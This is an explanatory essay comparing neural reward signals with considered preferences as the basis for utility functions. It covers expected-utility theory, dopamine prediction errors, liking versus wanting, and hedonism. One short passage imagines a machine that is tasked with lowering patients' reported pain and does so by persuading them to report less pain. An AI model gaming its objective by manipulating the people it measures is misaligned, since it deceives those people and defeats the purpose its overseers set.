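# Whether utility functions should be defined over neural reward signals or over considered human preferences

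## Utility functions and the question of what they measure

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better or more preferred outcomes. Economists, philosophers and designers of AI systems all use utility functions, but the mathematics doesn't determine what the numbers should measure. One answer is something the brain produces while a person experiences an outcome, such as pleasure or the neural activity that registers reward. A competing answer is the person's considered preferences, meaning what she would prefer after adequate information and reflection.

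Most of the time the two answers rank outcomes alike, because people tend to want what they enjoy, but sometimes the rankings differ. Suppose a woman suspects, correctly, that her late father informed on his neighbours, and a sealed letter among his papers would confirm it. Reading the letter would make the rest of her life somewhat sadder, whereas her suspicion would fade within a year if she burned it. The letter's contents would not affect any practical decision. She thinks it over for a month, with a fair idea of how each course would feel, and concludes that she would rather know. A utility function defined over pleasure ranks burning the letter higher, while one defined over considered preferences ranks reading it higher. Both functions are mathematically valid. The question is which of these quantities, if either, a utility function should be defined over, and whether the answer depends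 on what the function is for.

### From pleasure to preference

Broome (1991), in *Utility*, points out that the word ordinarily means usefulness, and that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, narrowed it to one sort of usefulness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. An umbrella has utility in this sense because it keeps its owner dry. Bentham wrote of the items on his list that "all this in the present case comes to the same thing". The woman with the letter is a reason to doubt this, because knowing the truth may be a good to her without being a pleasure.

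Bentham could pass over the difference because he thought pleasure and pain both determine what people do and show what they ought to do. In his view, a thing is in a person's interest when it adds to the sum of her pleasures or reduces the sum of her pains, and a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. If he was right on every count, a single quantity explains choice, measures welfare and settles questions of morals and legislation. In a note for a later edition, he complained that the word "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had hindered acceptance of the principle.

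Nineteenth-century economists kept Bentham's meaning of utility, but their successors gradually dropped it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, identify two standard arguments for the change. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The second is that measuring it is unnecessary, since rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever brings them the most, and their choices therefore already show what that is.

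Vilfredo Pareto and the other economists known as ordinalists took the worry about measurement furthest. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their position with drinks. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer may assign the three drinks the numbers 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit the choices equally well, because only the order is meaningful. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that economists rebuilt their analysis on preferences alone in the 1930s and 1940s, and seemed to have permanently ended its link with utilitarianism.

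Utility numbers that only rank outcomes are of little use for choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with two gambles. One gives even chances of prizes numbered 2 and 4, for an average of 3. The other gives even chances of prizes numbered 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. Renumbering the best prize from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the recommended gamble changes even though the person's preferences have not. A theory of choice under risk therefore needs numbers whose spacing is also meaningful.

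### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1926 the mathematician Frank Ramsey found a way to derive such numbers from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in their 1944 book on game theory. Their method uses a person's ranking of lotteries, which are prospects that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It works if the person's preferences meet four conditions, called axioms.

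Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that whenever she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good to her as B, so no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every risk of it, however small. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the lotteries are otherwise identical. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth condition, that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the number of stages in the draw. Presentations with four axioms usually build this condition into the definition of a lottery.

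The theorem states that if a person's preferences satisfy these conditions, there is a function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function is also unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents her preferences, then another function u' represents them in the same way exactly when u' = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out both halves of the theorem, existence and uniqueness, in a language that lets a computer check every step of the proof. The proof is therefore secure, and the disagreements are about the axioms and the meaning of u.

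Take a person who ranks a concert above an evening at home, and an evening at home above an evening of illness. To find how far apart these lie for her, an interviewer offers her a choice between staying at home for certain and a gamble between the concert and the illness, and varies the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. She reaches that point when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of illness. Two of the numbers are free, so set u(concert) = 1 and u(illness) = 0. Since she is indifferent between home and the gamble, the two must have the same expected utility:

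u(home) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The interviewer can use this number to predict her choices between gambles that nobody has offered her. An even chance of the concert or an evening at home has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. She should therefore prefer it to an 80% chance of the concert with a 20% chance of illness, which has expected utility 0.8. The reasoning behind this prediction is the core of the theorem's proof. Independence allows the interviewer to replace "home" in any lottery with the 70–30 gamble that she finds equally good. Once he has replaced every intermediate outcome this way, each lottery reduces to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the larger chance of the best.

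One dispute about the axioms depends on what a preference is. If preferring A to B is just choosing A over B, completeness holds automatically, since a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead treat preference as a judgment that explains choice, and judgments can be incomplete. Someone may have no settled view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Considered preferences are judgments of this kind, so anyone building a utility function from them cannot assume completeness. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to swap C for A, and end up where she started with less money.

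### What the 0.7 reports

The value u(home) = 0.7 places an evening at home seven tenths of the way up from the illness to the concert. That position stays the same under every permitted rescaling, but the ratio of home's utility to the concert's does not. For example, u' = 50u − 40 gives the concert 10, the evening at home −5 and the illness −40, and it predicts exactly the same choices as u. Home's utility has gone from 70% of the concert's to a negative number, although the person's feelings and choices haven't changed. So u(home) = 0.7 doesn't mean that an evening at home gives 70% of the pleasure of a concert.

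A person's utility for an outcome reflects both what she thinks of the outcomes and how she feels about taking chances on them, so it is not a position on a scale of pleasure. Suppose a reliable scale of pleasantness existed, and three people all scored −4 for the illness, 2 for the evening at home and 6 for the concert. A person who cared only about her average pleasure would be indifferent between the evening at home and a gamble with a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of the illness, because 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2. A more cautious person might require a 70% chance of the concert, and a bolder one might accept 50%. Their utilities for the evening at home would be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, though all three found it equally pleasant. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* states that the numbers are cardinal, meaning that their spacing carries information, only through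 the probabilities in the lotteries.

The 70% need not reflect pleasure, since it would be the same if the woman found concerts tedious but had promised to hear a friend play. A follower of Bentham can reply that the 0.7 does mark a place on the pleasure scale, because a rational person cares only about pleasure and is neutral towards risks to it. But these are substantial claims about value and rationality, and neither follows from the axioms.

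Because "utility" can refer to either preference or welfare, it is easy to prove something about preference and then present it as a result about welfare. Broome says in *Lessons from economics* that using "utility" to mean a person's good has caused mistakes in economics since the mid-twentieth century and, more recently, in philosophy. He wants writers to say "good", "well-being" or "benefit" when that is what they mean.

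### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman and colleagues proposed the terms "decision utility" and "experienced utility" to distinguish the two ideas. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, inferred from those choices. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the standard example. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome feels while the person lives through it, which is close to what Bentham meant by utility. Kahneman later proposed that the value of a whole episode is the sum of its moments, but the distinction does not depend on that theory.

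To show that decision utility and experienced utility can differ, the paper describes a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster without preference. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utilities are very different.

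The old argument that choices reveal pleasure holds only if people aim at pleasure and are good at getting it. The man with the toasters presumably aims at pleasure but fails to get it because he doesn't remember the shock. If somebody told him about it before breakfast, he would pick the safe toaster, and his informed preference would then agree with his experience. The woman with the letter already knows that reading it will hurt and wants to read it anyway, so more information wouldn't bring her preference into line with her experience. Much of the apparent conflict between pleasure and preference is like the toaster case and disappears once preferences are well informed. The dispute between the two accounts of utility is about the remaining cases.

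Considered preferences also differ from decision utility. The woman may conclude that she wants to know and still leave the letter in its drawer every evening. She gives comfort more weight when she chooses than when she judges. Deriving considered preferences from actual ones requires a correction procedure, which philosophers call idealisation, and observed behaviour alone does not provide it.

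A neural reward signal is not experienced utility. The term covers several distinct quantities in the brain activity that registers, predicts or responds to reward. Kahneman and colleagues accept physiological measures, alongside people's own reports, as evidence of how a moment feels. That is a much weaker proposal than defining utility as the signal. When the signal is high but the person is plainly miserable, a researcher who treats the signal as evidence will conclude that something is wrong with the measurement, while one who defines utility as the signal has to conclude that the person is doing well.

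### Four jobs for one function

Some of the disagreement about what utility "really" is comes from people wanting the function for different purposes. These include describing or predicting choices, measuring how well a person's life goes, ranking outcomes morally, and serving as a machine's objective.

Decision utility is the natural candidate for describing choices. It predicts that the man will keep using both toasters, whereas a function based on his pain would wrongly predict that he avoids one of them. But decision utility fails as a measure of how his life is going, because it ranks mornings with a shock as no worse than mornings without one.

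Theories of well-being try to say what makes a person's life go well, and philosophers usually sort them into three families. The hedonic account defines a person's utility as the balance of pleasure over displeasure in her experience. The preference account defines it as the degree to which her preferences, usually her considered ones, are satisfied. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Reading the letter makes the woman's life go worse on the hedonic account but better on the preference account, since she gets what she wants on reflection. An objective list that includes knowledge also counts the reading as a benefit to her, and would do so even if she had preferred to burn the letter.

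Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis of experienced utility to situations where a separate value judgment has already made experience the relevant standard. Such a judgment is plausible for a painful medical procedure, but much less plausible for a decision about whether to learn the truth about one's father.

A moral ranking has to take in more than one person, so it needs a common scale on which to compare them. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do not provide one on their own, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. A person's preferences may also concern things other than their own welfare. Suppose a man gives up his holiday to pay for the schooling of children he will never meet. His preference for their schooling belongs in any description of his choices, but it is far less clear that their success at school makes his own life go better. A moral theory that counted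 their benefit for him as well as for them might be counting it twice.

For a person, preferences come first and the theorist looks for numbers to represent them. The designer of an AI system may instead write down the numbers, or a procedure that produces them, and the system's behaviour follows from those. A function that accurately describes human choices would make the system reproduce the mistakes in those choices. A machine working from the amnesiac's decision utility, for example, would have no reason to unplug the faulty toaster. A good measure of well-being may also fail as a machine's objective, but for a different reason. A doctor can learn a great deal from patients' reports of pain, as long as nobody tries to change the reports except by relieving the pain. A machine tasked with lowering the reported numbers could do so in other ways, such as persuading the patients to report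 less pain.

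## What neural reward signals are

When a thirsty monkey gets a sip of juice, some neurons in its brain respond to how far the juice exceeds what it expected. Activity elsewhere tracks how much reward the monkey can now expect, how pleasant the juice is, or how motivated the monkey is to get more. These are different signals, though it is natural to speak of them as one because they usually rise and fall together. Experimenters can change one without changing the others, and a utility function defined over one would rank outcomes differently from a function defined over another.

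### Reward prediction errors

The most closely studied of these signals comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in macaque monkeys in 1997. The neurons fired faster when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual stimulus preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the stimulus instead of the juice. If no juice followed the stimulus, their firing dropped.

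This pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. At time step t the learner is in a state s_t. It receives a reward r_t as it leaves that state and arrives in a new state s_{t+1}. It also has an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from any state s. The reward prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

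The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The first two terms together are the learner's revised estimate of the value of s_t, based on the reward it received and the state it reached. The last term is its earlier estimate. The learner raises V(s_t) when δ_t is positive, which means things went better than expected, and lowers it when δ_t is negative.

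Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, simulated the conditioning experiment with this formula, using γ = 0.98 and a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after a cue. On the first trial, the error was 0 at the cue and 1 at the reward. By trial 300, it was 0.817 at the cue (0.98¹⁰, the reward's value discounted over ten steps) and 0 at the reward. When Zhu withheld the reward, the error was still 0.817 at the cue but −1 when the reward was due.

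The momentary prediction error is an unpromising candidate for utility. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine neurons do not respond to a fully predicted reward. If utility were the prediction error, a woman who enjoys the same good, fully expected coffee every morning would get no utility from drinking it. The firing rate also has less room to register bad surprises than good ones, because it cannot fall below zero.

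### Why the errors do not add up to welfare

A defender of the proposal could reply that the coffee did produce an error earlier, when the woman learned it was coming. Perhaps the errors measure welfare when added up over a whole life. This sum has a simple form.

Take an episode that runs from a first state s_0 to a final state s_T, and suppose that the learner's estimates V stay fixed throughout. Multiply each error by γᵗ and add them, with every sum running from t = 0 to T − 1:

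Σ γᵗδ_t = Σ γᵗr_t + Σ γᵗ⁺¹V(s_{t+1}) − Σ γᵗV(s_t).

Every estimate from V(s_1) to V(s_{T−1}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount each time, so these terms cancel. Only the two ends remain:

Σ γᵗδ_t = Σ γᵗr_t + γᵀV(s_T) − V(s_0).

No reward follows the final state, so V(s_T) = 0. The discounted sum of the errors therefore equals the discounted total reward minus V(s_0), the total the learner expected at the start.

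Zhu's simulation illustrates the result. On the first trial, the learner has an error of 1 when the reward arrives ten steps after the cue, which is worth 0.817 when discounted back to the cue. On the trained trial, the error is 0.817 at the cue itself. The totals agree because the rewards are the same and both trials start before the cue, when the learner expects nothing. If the reward fails to arrive after training, the total is 0.817 − 0.817 = 0.

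Engineers rely on the same cancellation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) uses it to estimate how much better an agent's actions turned out than its value estimate implied. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) freezes the value estimates before computing the errors. A brain keeps revising its estimates as it learns, so the cancellation there is only approximate.

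Suppose two women, Ana and Beth, receive exactly the same rewards at the same times, with a discounted total of 50. Reward here means how pleasant each moment is, including any disappointment or delight. Ana grew up expecting 70 and Beth 20, so Ana's prediction errors sum to −20 and Beth's to 30, although neither ever felt better than the other. Clara, who expected 90 and received 90, scores 0 and so ranks below Beth. On this measure, parents could also improve a child's life by 10 points by making her expect 10 points less, even if nothing that later happened to her felt any different.

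The sum of errors is less peculiar as a guide to one person's decisions. Ana's starting expectation is fixed when she chooses, so the option that gives her the largest sum also gives her the largest total reward. The sum causes problems when it is used to compare people who started with different expectations or to evaluate a policy that changes expectations, and measures of welfare have to do both.

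Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness as reward prediction error. They treat reward as pleasure and argue that happiness is different, since a passenger who gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed has had a pleasure but is not happy. They also prove that an agent with accurate knowledge of its environment has an expected happiness of zero, which they connect to evidence that people often drift back towards their usual level of happiness after a large gain or loss. This is a reasonable prediction for a theory of mood. But if the definition were used as a theory of welfare, someone who understood her life perfectly would have an expected welfare of zero, however good her life was.

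Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure and risky rewards and periodically rated their happiness. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward. They call the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which makes a reward and the surprise it causes nearly equal.

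Using the total of r_t instead of the prediction error raises two problems. First, r_t is whatever drives learning, and the formula doesn't specify whether that is pleasure. Second, its zero point is arbitrary. Daswani and Leike note that adding the same constant to every reward changes the total but leaves the learning problem unchanged. A theorist who wants to say that a life contained more good than bad therefore needs a zero point from outside the learning model.

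### A rival account of dopamine

Researchers again disagree about whether dopamine carries a prediction error. The main rival to that account is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency of causal relation). In this model, as *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains it, an animal that receives a reward searches back through memory for the cause. It compares how strongly it remembers a cue at moments of reward with how strongly it remembers that cue in general. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes dopamine in this model as a signal of causal association instead of a prediction error.

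The two accounts make different predictions about the order of learning. In the standard version of the prediction-error model, the response to the cue and the dip when a reward fails to arrive should develop together, or the dip should come first. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the cue response emerged after about 25 trials without reward, whereas the dip took about 107, which counts against the standard version. The paper allows that a modified version, in which animals learn that a reward follows the cue before they learn its timing, might fit the results.

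Other evidence favours prediction. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving animals extra rewards, and found that the link weakened more when the extra rewards came without any cue. They took this as evidence that animals predict rewards from cues. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat several cues for one reward as a single cue, which would protect the original link whenever some cue came before the extra reward. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* found that dopamine responses to cues in monkeys tracked prediction errors. But dopamine release varied with the size of the reward at only 17 of 37 recording sites, so even a good recording from one site may miss much of what dopamine does.

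If ANCCR is correct, the summation result does not describe dopamine. That would not support using dopamine as utility, because a signal that a tone causes juice is useful to an animal but does not measure how much the animal benefits.

### Value signals and the common currency

The term V(s) in the formula also appears to have a counterpart in the brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, and in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks how much a person values each option. Researchers often call this activity a "common currency", because someone choosing between a meal and a concert needs some way to compare them.

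Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, use the phrase for a related finding about pleasure. In brain-imaging studies, food, sex, drugs, music, art and the sight of friends all produce very similar patterns of activity. They caution that imaging could miss small differences between the circuits for different rewards. Even if a symphony and a sandwich activated the same region equally, that would not establish that they have equal value.

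Zhu also points out that researchers who know only that neural activity rises with value can use their measurements only to rank options, as the ordinalists did with choices. To claim that one option is much better than another, researchers must also assume that activity rises linearly with value.

A value signal is a forecast and can be wrong. In the example of the amnesiac with the two toasters, the signal would presumably agree with decision utility and fail to predict the pain. Adding up a value signal over time would also count the same benefit repeatedly. If a man books a holiday in January and travels in July, his estimate of future reward includes the holiday on every day in between. Any pleasure he takes in looking forward to it is a separate reward, which belongs in r_t on the day he feels it.

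The mid-anterior part of the orbitofrontal cortex may track pleasure more directly. When people eat a lot of one food, that food becomes less pleasant to them while other foods do not, and this region also responds less to that food. Since the food itself has not changed, the activity cannot simply reflect its sweetness. Berridge and Kringelbach regard this as the strongest kind of correlational evidence, but they doubt that the cortex is needed to produce pleasure. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobes of thousands of patients, who kept most of their capacity for enjoyment as far as anyone could tell. The activity may therefore represent pleasure that other parts of the brain produce.

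### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues altered the brains of rats to find what produces pleasure, and measured the effects on two components of reward. Liking is the pleasure taken in a reward, and wanting is the motivational pull towards it. Rats cannot report pleasure, so the experimenters judged liking from their reactions to tastes. Sugar makes rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically, while bitter tastes make them gape and shake their heads. Human newborns and other primates react similarly. These reactions change with hunger and learned preference even when the taste stays the same, so they are more than a reflex response to sweetness. The experimenters measured wanting by how much the rats ate or how hard they worked for a reward.

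Berridge and Kringelbach, together with Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, report the following results.

| What the experimenters did to the rats | Wanting | Liking reactions to sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked dopamine with drugs | Less seeking of food | No change |
| Injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens | More work for sugar when a sugar cue appeared | No change |
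| Stimulated the lateral hypothalamus electrically | At least four times as much eating | No increase, and some signs of disgust |
| Injected an opioid into a "hotspot" in the nucleus accumbens | About twice as much eating | At least doubled |
| Injected an opioid into a "coldspot" further back | More eating | About halved |

The nucleus accumbens is a small structure deep in the front of the brain that receives much of the dopamine system's output. It contains a hotspot where opioids make sugar more pleasant, which in a rat is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a tenth of the structure. Outside the hotspot, opioids still make rats eat more, but they do not make sugar more pleasant.

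Dopamine seems not to be the source of pleasure, as was once thought. The psychologist Roy Wise proposed in 1980 that dopamine connections turn sensations into pleasure, but he had withdrawn the idea by the mid-1990s. Rats with only about 1% of their normal dopamine still show normal liking reactions to sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Some Parkinson's patients who take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

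A second hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Damage there makes rats respond to sugar with disgust, and its neurons offer some of the best evidence of a signal for pleasure. They normally fire more for sugar than for a solution that rats dislike because it is three times as salty as seawater. Berridge and colleagues gave rats a hormone and a diuretic that depleted their sodium. The rats then liked the salt as much as the sugar, and the neurons fired as vigorously for it. The salt tasted as strong as before, so the neurons were evidently responding to its pleasantness.

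The amphetamine experiment also offers a model of craving. Rats that had learned to associate a cue with sugar worked harder for sugar during the 30 seconds when the cue was present, even though no sugar came. Amphetamine magnified this extra effort but did not increase effort when the cue was absent. Berridge and colleagues propose that repeated use of addictive drugs makes this system more sensitive in susceptible people, so that drug cues provoke stronger wanting even if the drug gives less pleasure than before. Crack cocaine users sometimes search the floor for white granules that they know are not cocaine.

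A wanting signal therefore tracks neither pleasure nor considered preference. The cocaine user searching the floor would not enjoy the granules and does not believe they are worth having. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* identifies desires with a state of the reward system. If it is right, brain measurements could reveal people's desires as they stand, including cravings, rather than their considered preferences.

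### Electrodes and the question of pleasure

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to deliver electrical stimulation to their own brains. Hungry rats often ignored food to keep stimulating themselves, and Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers in the brain". Philosophers have since based thought experiments about wireheading on such results.

A rat's repeated lever pressing is evidence of what it will work for, and so of its decision utility. Inferring that the rat enjoys the stimulation requires assuming that animals work only for what feels good. These electrodes were often placed in the lateral hypothalamus, where stimulation made rats eat more without liking their food more. The stimulation itself might still feel good, even if it doesn't make sugar taste better. Olds treated the question as open in his last publication, in 1977.

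Human patients can say how brain stimulation feels. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in institutionalised psychiatric patients and gave some of them a button to control the current. His best-known case is patient B-19, a young man with depression whom Heath also tried to make heterosexual, an aim that doctors now recognise as unethical. B-19 pressed the button eagerly. Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and a compulsion to masturbate.

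Berridge and Kringelbach note that Heath never quoted his patient B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. The current never replaced sex for B-19, and it made him want more sex and more stimulation. They conclude that the electrode probably produced wanting. The absence of a quotation is weak evidence, though, because Heath had talked to the patient and did report pleasure. But his account includes no separate measure of liking, so readers cannot tell how much of his description he inferred from the button-pressing.

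Later studies of electrodes in the nucleus accumbens are more informative because the researchers asked about pleasure directly. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) reported no liking effects when they stimulated depressed patients, who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One patient noticed no change but said he planned to visit Cologne's cathedral, which he had never seen, and he went the day after his operation. Another said she would like to take up bowling again. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause pleasure and that others clearly relieve pain or distress. The important result for a utility function is that stimulation can create a new goal without any pleasure that the patient notices.

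### From a brain measurement to a claim about welfare

In *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, Zhu (2025) argues that neural data can support a conclusion about welfare only through a validated computational model and a defended normative standard. Zhu wrote the preprint as an undergraduate at University College London, and a revised, peer-reviewed version appeared in the *UCL Journal of Economics* in 2026.

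Zhu sets four conditions. Researchers must show that their measurement tracks what they say it tracks. They must rule out, or at least acknowledge, rival models of decision-making that fit the same data but lead to different conclusions about welfare. They must state and defend their standard of welfare. Finally, anyone who bases policy on the results must explain how to apply them fairly.

Neural data could in principle distinguish between two theories of smoking. One holds that people who take up smoking are pursuing a stable long-run objective and make no mistake. The other holds that cues temporarily give short-run desires too much weight. In Zhu's analysis, both theories predict the same smoking behavior, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to stop. They imply different prediction errors, but Zhu judges that existing studies cannot separate them.

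Suppose better studies favoured the second theory. In Zhu's model a smoker acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility,

λu_L + (1 − λ)u_S,

where λ is the weight on the long run and cues reduce it. Measurements might reveal that λ falls when the smoker sees a cigarette. They would not reveal that u_L is the right measure of how well the smoker's life goes. An evaluator brings in a separate function U to score the results, and because nothing the smoker does and nothing in the smoker's brain depends on U, no quantity of such data could identify it. The philosopher Fumagalli, in *(F)utility Exposed*, is more pessimistic still, and argues that severe conceptual and evidential problems affect the attempts to measure utility in the brain in the first place.

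A hedonist could reply that if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, a well-validated marker of pleasure would be enough. Suppose neuroscientists found human brain activity that matched people's reports of pleasantness across food, music and company, and still matched them when the same stimulus became more or less pleasant. A hedonist could use that activity to compare the amnesiac's mornings with each toaster, without relying on his memory.

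This reply supplies what Zhu's argument needs on the normative standard. The revised paper lists experienced utility among the standards an analyst may adopt, and the hedonist has adopted it. The marker could not show that the hedonist was right to adopt it, and the woman with her father's letter could accept the marker's forecast of sadness and still reject the standard.

The hedonist has a stronger reply to the demand for a computational model. Zhu's smoking example needs a model because we start from a person's choices and have to work out which are mistakes. Someone who can measure pleasure directly does not need to know why the person made those choices. Zhu could answer that "this activity tracks pleasure" is itself a simple model, but then the demand adds little to the requirement that the measurement be valid.

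The marker would still be hard for her to validate. The obvious check is against people's reports, but Berridge and colleagues think that objective reactions may sometimes give better access to the brain's pleasure systems. They cite cases in which a happy face shown too briefly to notice, or a very low dose of cocaine, produced liking reactions without any conscious pleasure. If the marker rose in such a case, a hedonist who values pleasure because of how it feels would have to say the person had gained nothing. The marker could also fail in untested conditions, for instance if a drug or an electrode acted directly on the neurons that produce it. She therefore has reason to treat the marker only as evidence of the feeling, as Kahneman and colleagues treat physiological measures.

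## Utility as the felt quality of experience

Someone can accept the hedonic account of utility without agreeing with Bentham that pleasure and pain determine everything people do. The main argument for it runs as follows:

1. Nothing is good or bad for a being unless it affects that being's experience.
2. What makes an experience good or bad for the being who has it is how pleasant or unpleasant it is.
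3. So a utility function that measures how well a being's life goes must measure pleasantness.

The case of a novelist who dies believing her last book has failed shows the appeal of the first premise. If readers love the book a century later, it is hard to see how that could do her any good. *Varieties of Hedonism* (Sobel 2002) rejects hedonism but grants that it seems odd for a person's well-being to change when nothing changes for her subjectively.

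As stated, the premise is too weak to support the conclusion. Both premises allow that a friend's love, which affects a woman's experience, might be good for her beyond the pleasure it brings. The hedonist needs the stronger claim that things are good or bad for a being only through their effect on experience. This claim implies that two people with identical experiences are equally well off, even if one has friends and the other has skilled impostors. Many philosophers reject hedonism for this reason, often citing the experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of simulated pleasures. A hedonist therefore needs an independent argument that pleasure is good and that nothing else is.

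### Two arguments that only pleasure is good

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that people get their concept of intrinsic goodness, the goodness a thing has apart from anything it leads to, from the felt quality of goodness. In her view, "intrinsically good" means having that quality, so pleasure is intrinsically good by definition and nothing else could be.

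The standard objection comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Someone who asks whether pleasure is good does not seem to be asking whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" cannot mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" often means good all things considered. A torturer's enjoyment is bad overall, because a disposition to enjoy suffering does so much harm, but it still feels good to him. She thinks the question is no longer open once "good" means intrinsically good, because nobody who understood the words could call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way.

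That test may show that there is always something good about pleasure, but Rawlette needs to show that "intrinsically good" means "pleasant". If it did, it would be a contradiction to say that knowing the truth is intrinsically good even when it brings no pleasure. The woman with her father's letter might say exactly this, and she would not be contradicting herself even if she were wrong.

A hedonist could drop the claim about meaning and argue only that pleasantness and goodness are the same property. Sobel points out that a man can recognise a cube without knowing that it has twelve edges, so two descriptions can pick out the same thing without anyone noticing. Pleasantness and goodness might be like this, but the hedonist would need evidence that they are, and reflecting on the word "good" will not supply it.

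In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that pleasure is probably the only good thing, based on how reliably different processes produce true moral beliefs. Through introspection, which here means attending to what an experience is like, people can reliably judge that a sound is loud. Sinhababu infers that introspection is also reliable when it leads them to believe that pleasure is good, just as Galileo could trust his telescope when he looked at Jupiter after testing it on distant objects on Earth. He argues that no other source of moral belief is reliable on its own. Societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so many of them must have been wrong, and evolution favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true.

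The main objection is that introspection cannot detect moral value. Loudness is part of how a sound seems, but goodness may be a judgment about an experience rather than part of how it feels. Two people could agree on exactly how a torturer's pleasure feels and still disagree about whether it is good.

Sinhababu answers with a second argument. He proposes that something is good if it should please every possible being with moral feelings. On his view, feelings are as they should be when they are accurate, and they are accurate when they resemble their objects, as a good picture does. Pleasure resembles pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everyone, and we detect goodness by detecting pleasure through introspection. The claim that accurate feelings resemble their objects is doubtful. A climber's fear of a loose ledge is accurate if the ledge is dangerous, though nothing about the ledge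 resembles fear. Without that claim, the second argument does not answer the objection to the first.

### Adding up moments

Even if pleasure is the only good, a utility function has to assign numbers to outcomes that last for hours or years. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously plotted the intensity of a person's pleasure as a curve. The person's happiness over any period would be the area between the curve and the zero line.

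Kahneman and colleagues worked out the assumptions needed to justify this. They start from moment utility, which they call "instant utility" and define as how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at a given instant. The scale needs a fixed zero. Thirty minutes at −1 add up to −30, but if every level were relabelled two points higher, the same half-hour would add up to +30. They place the zero at a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and compare it to water that feels neither hot nor cold. Neither von Neumann–Morgenstern utility nor the reward in a learning model has a natural zero of this kind.

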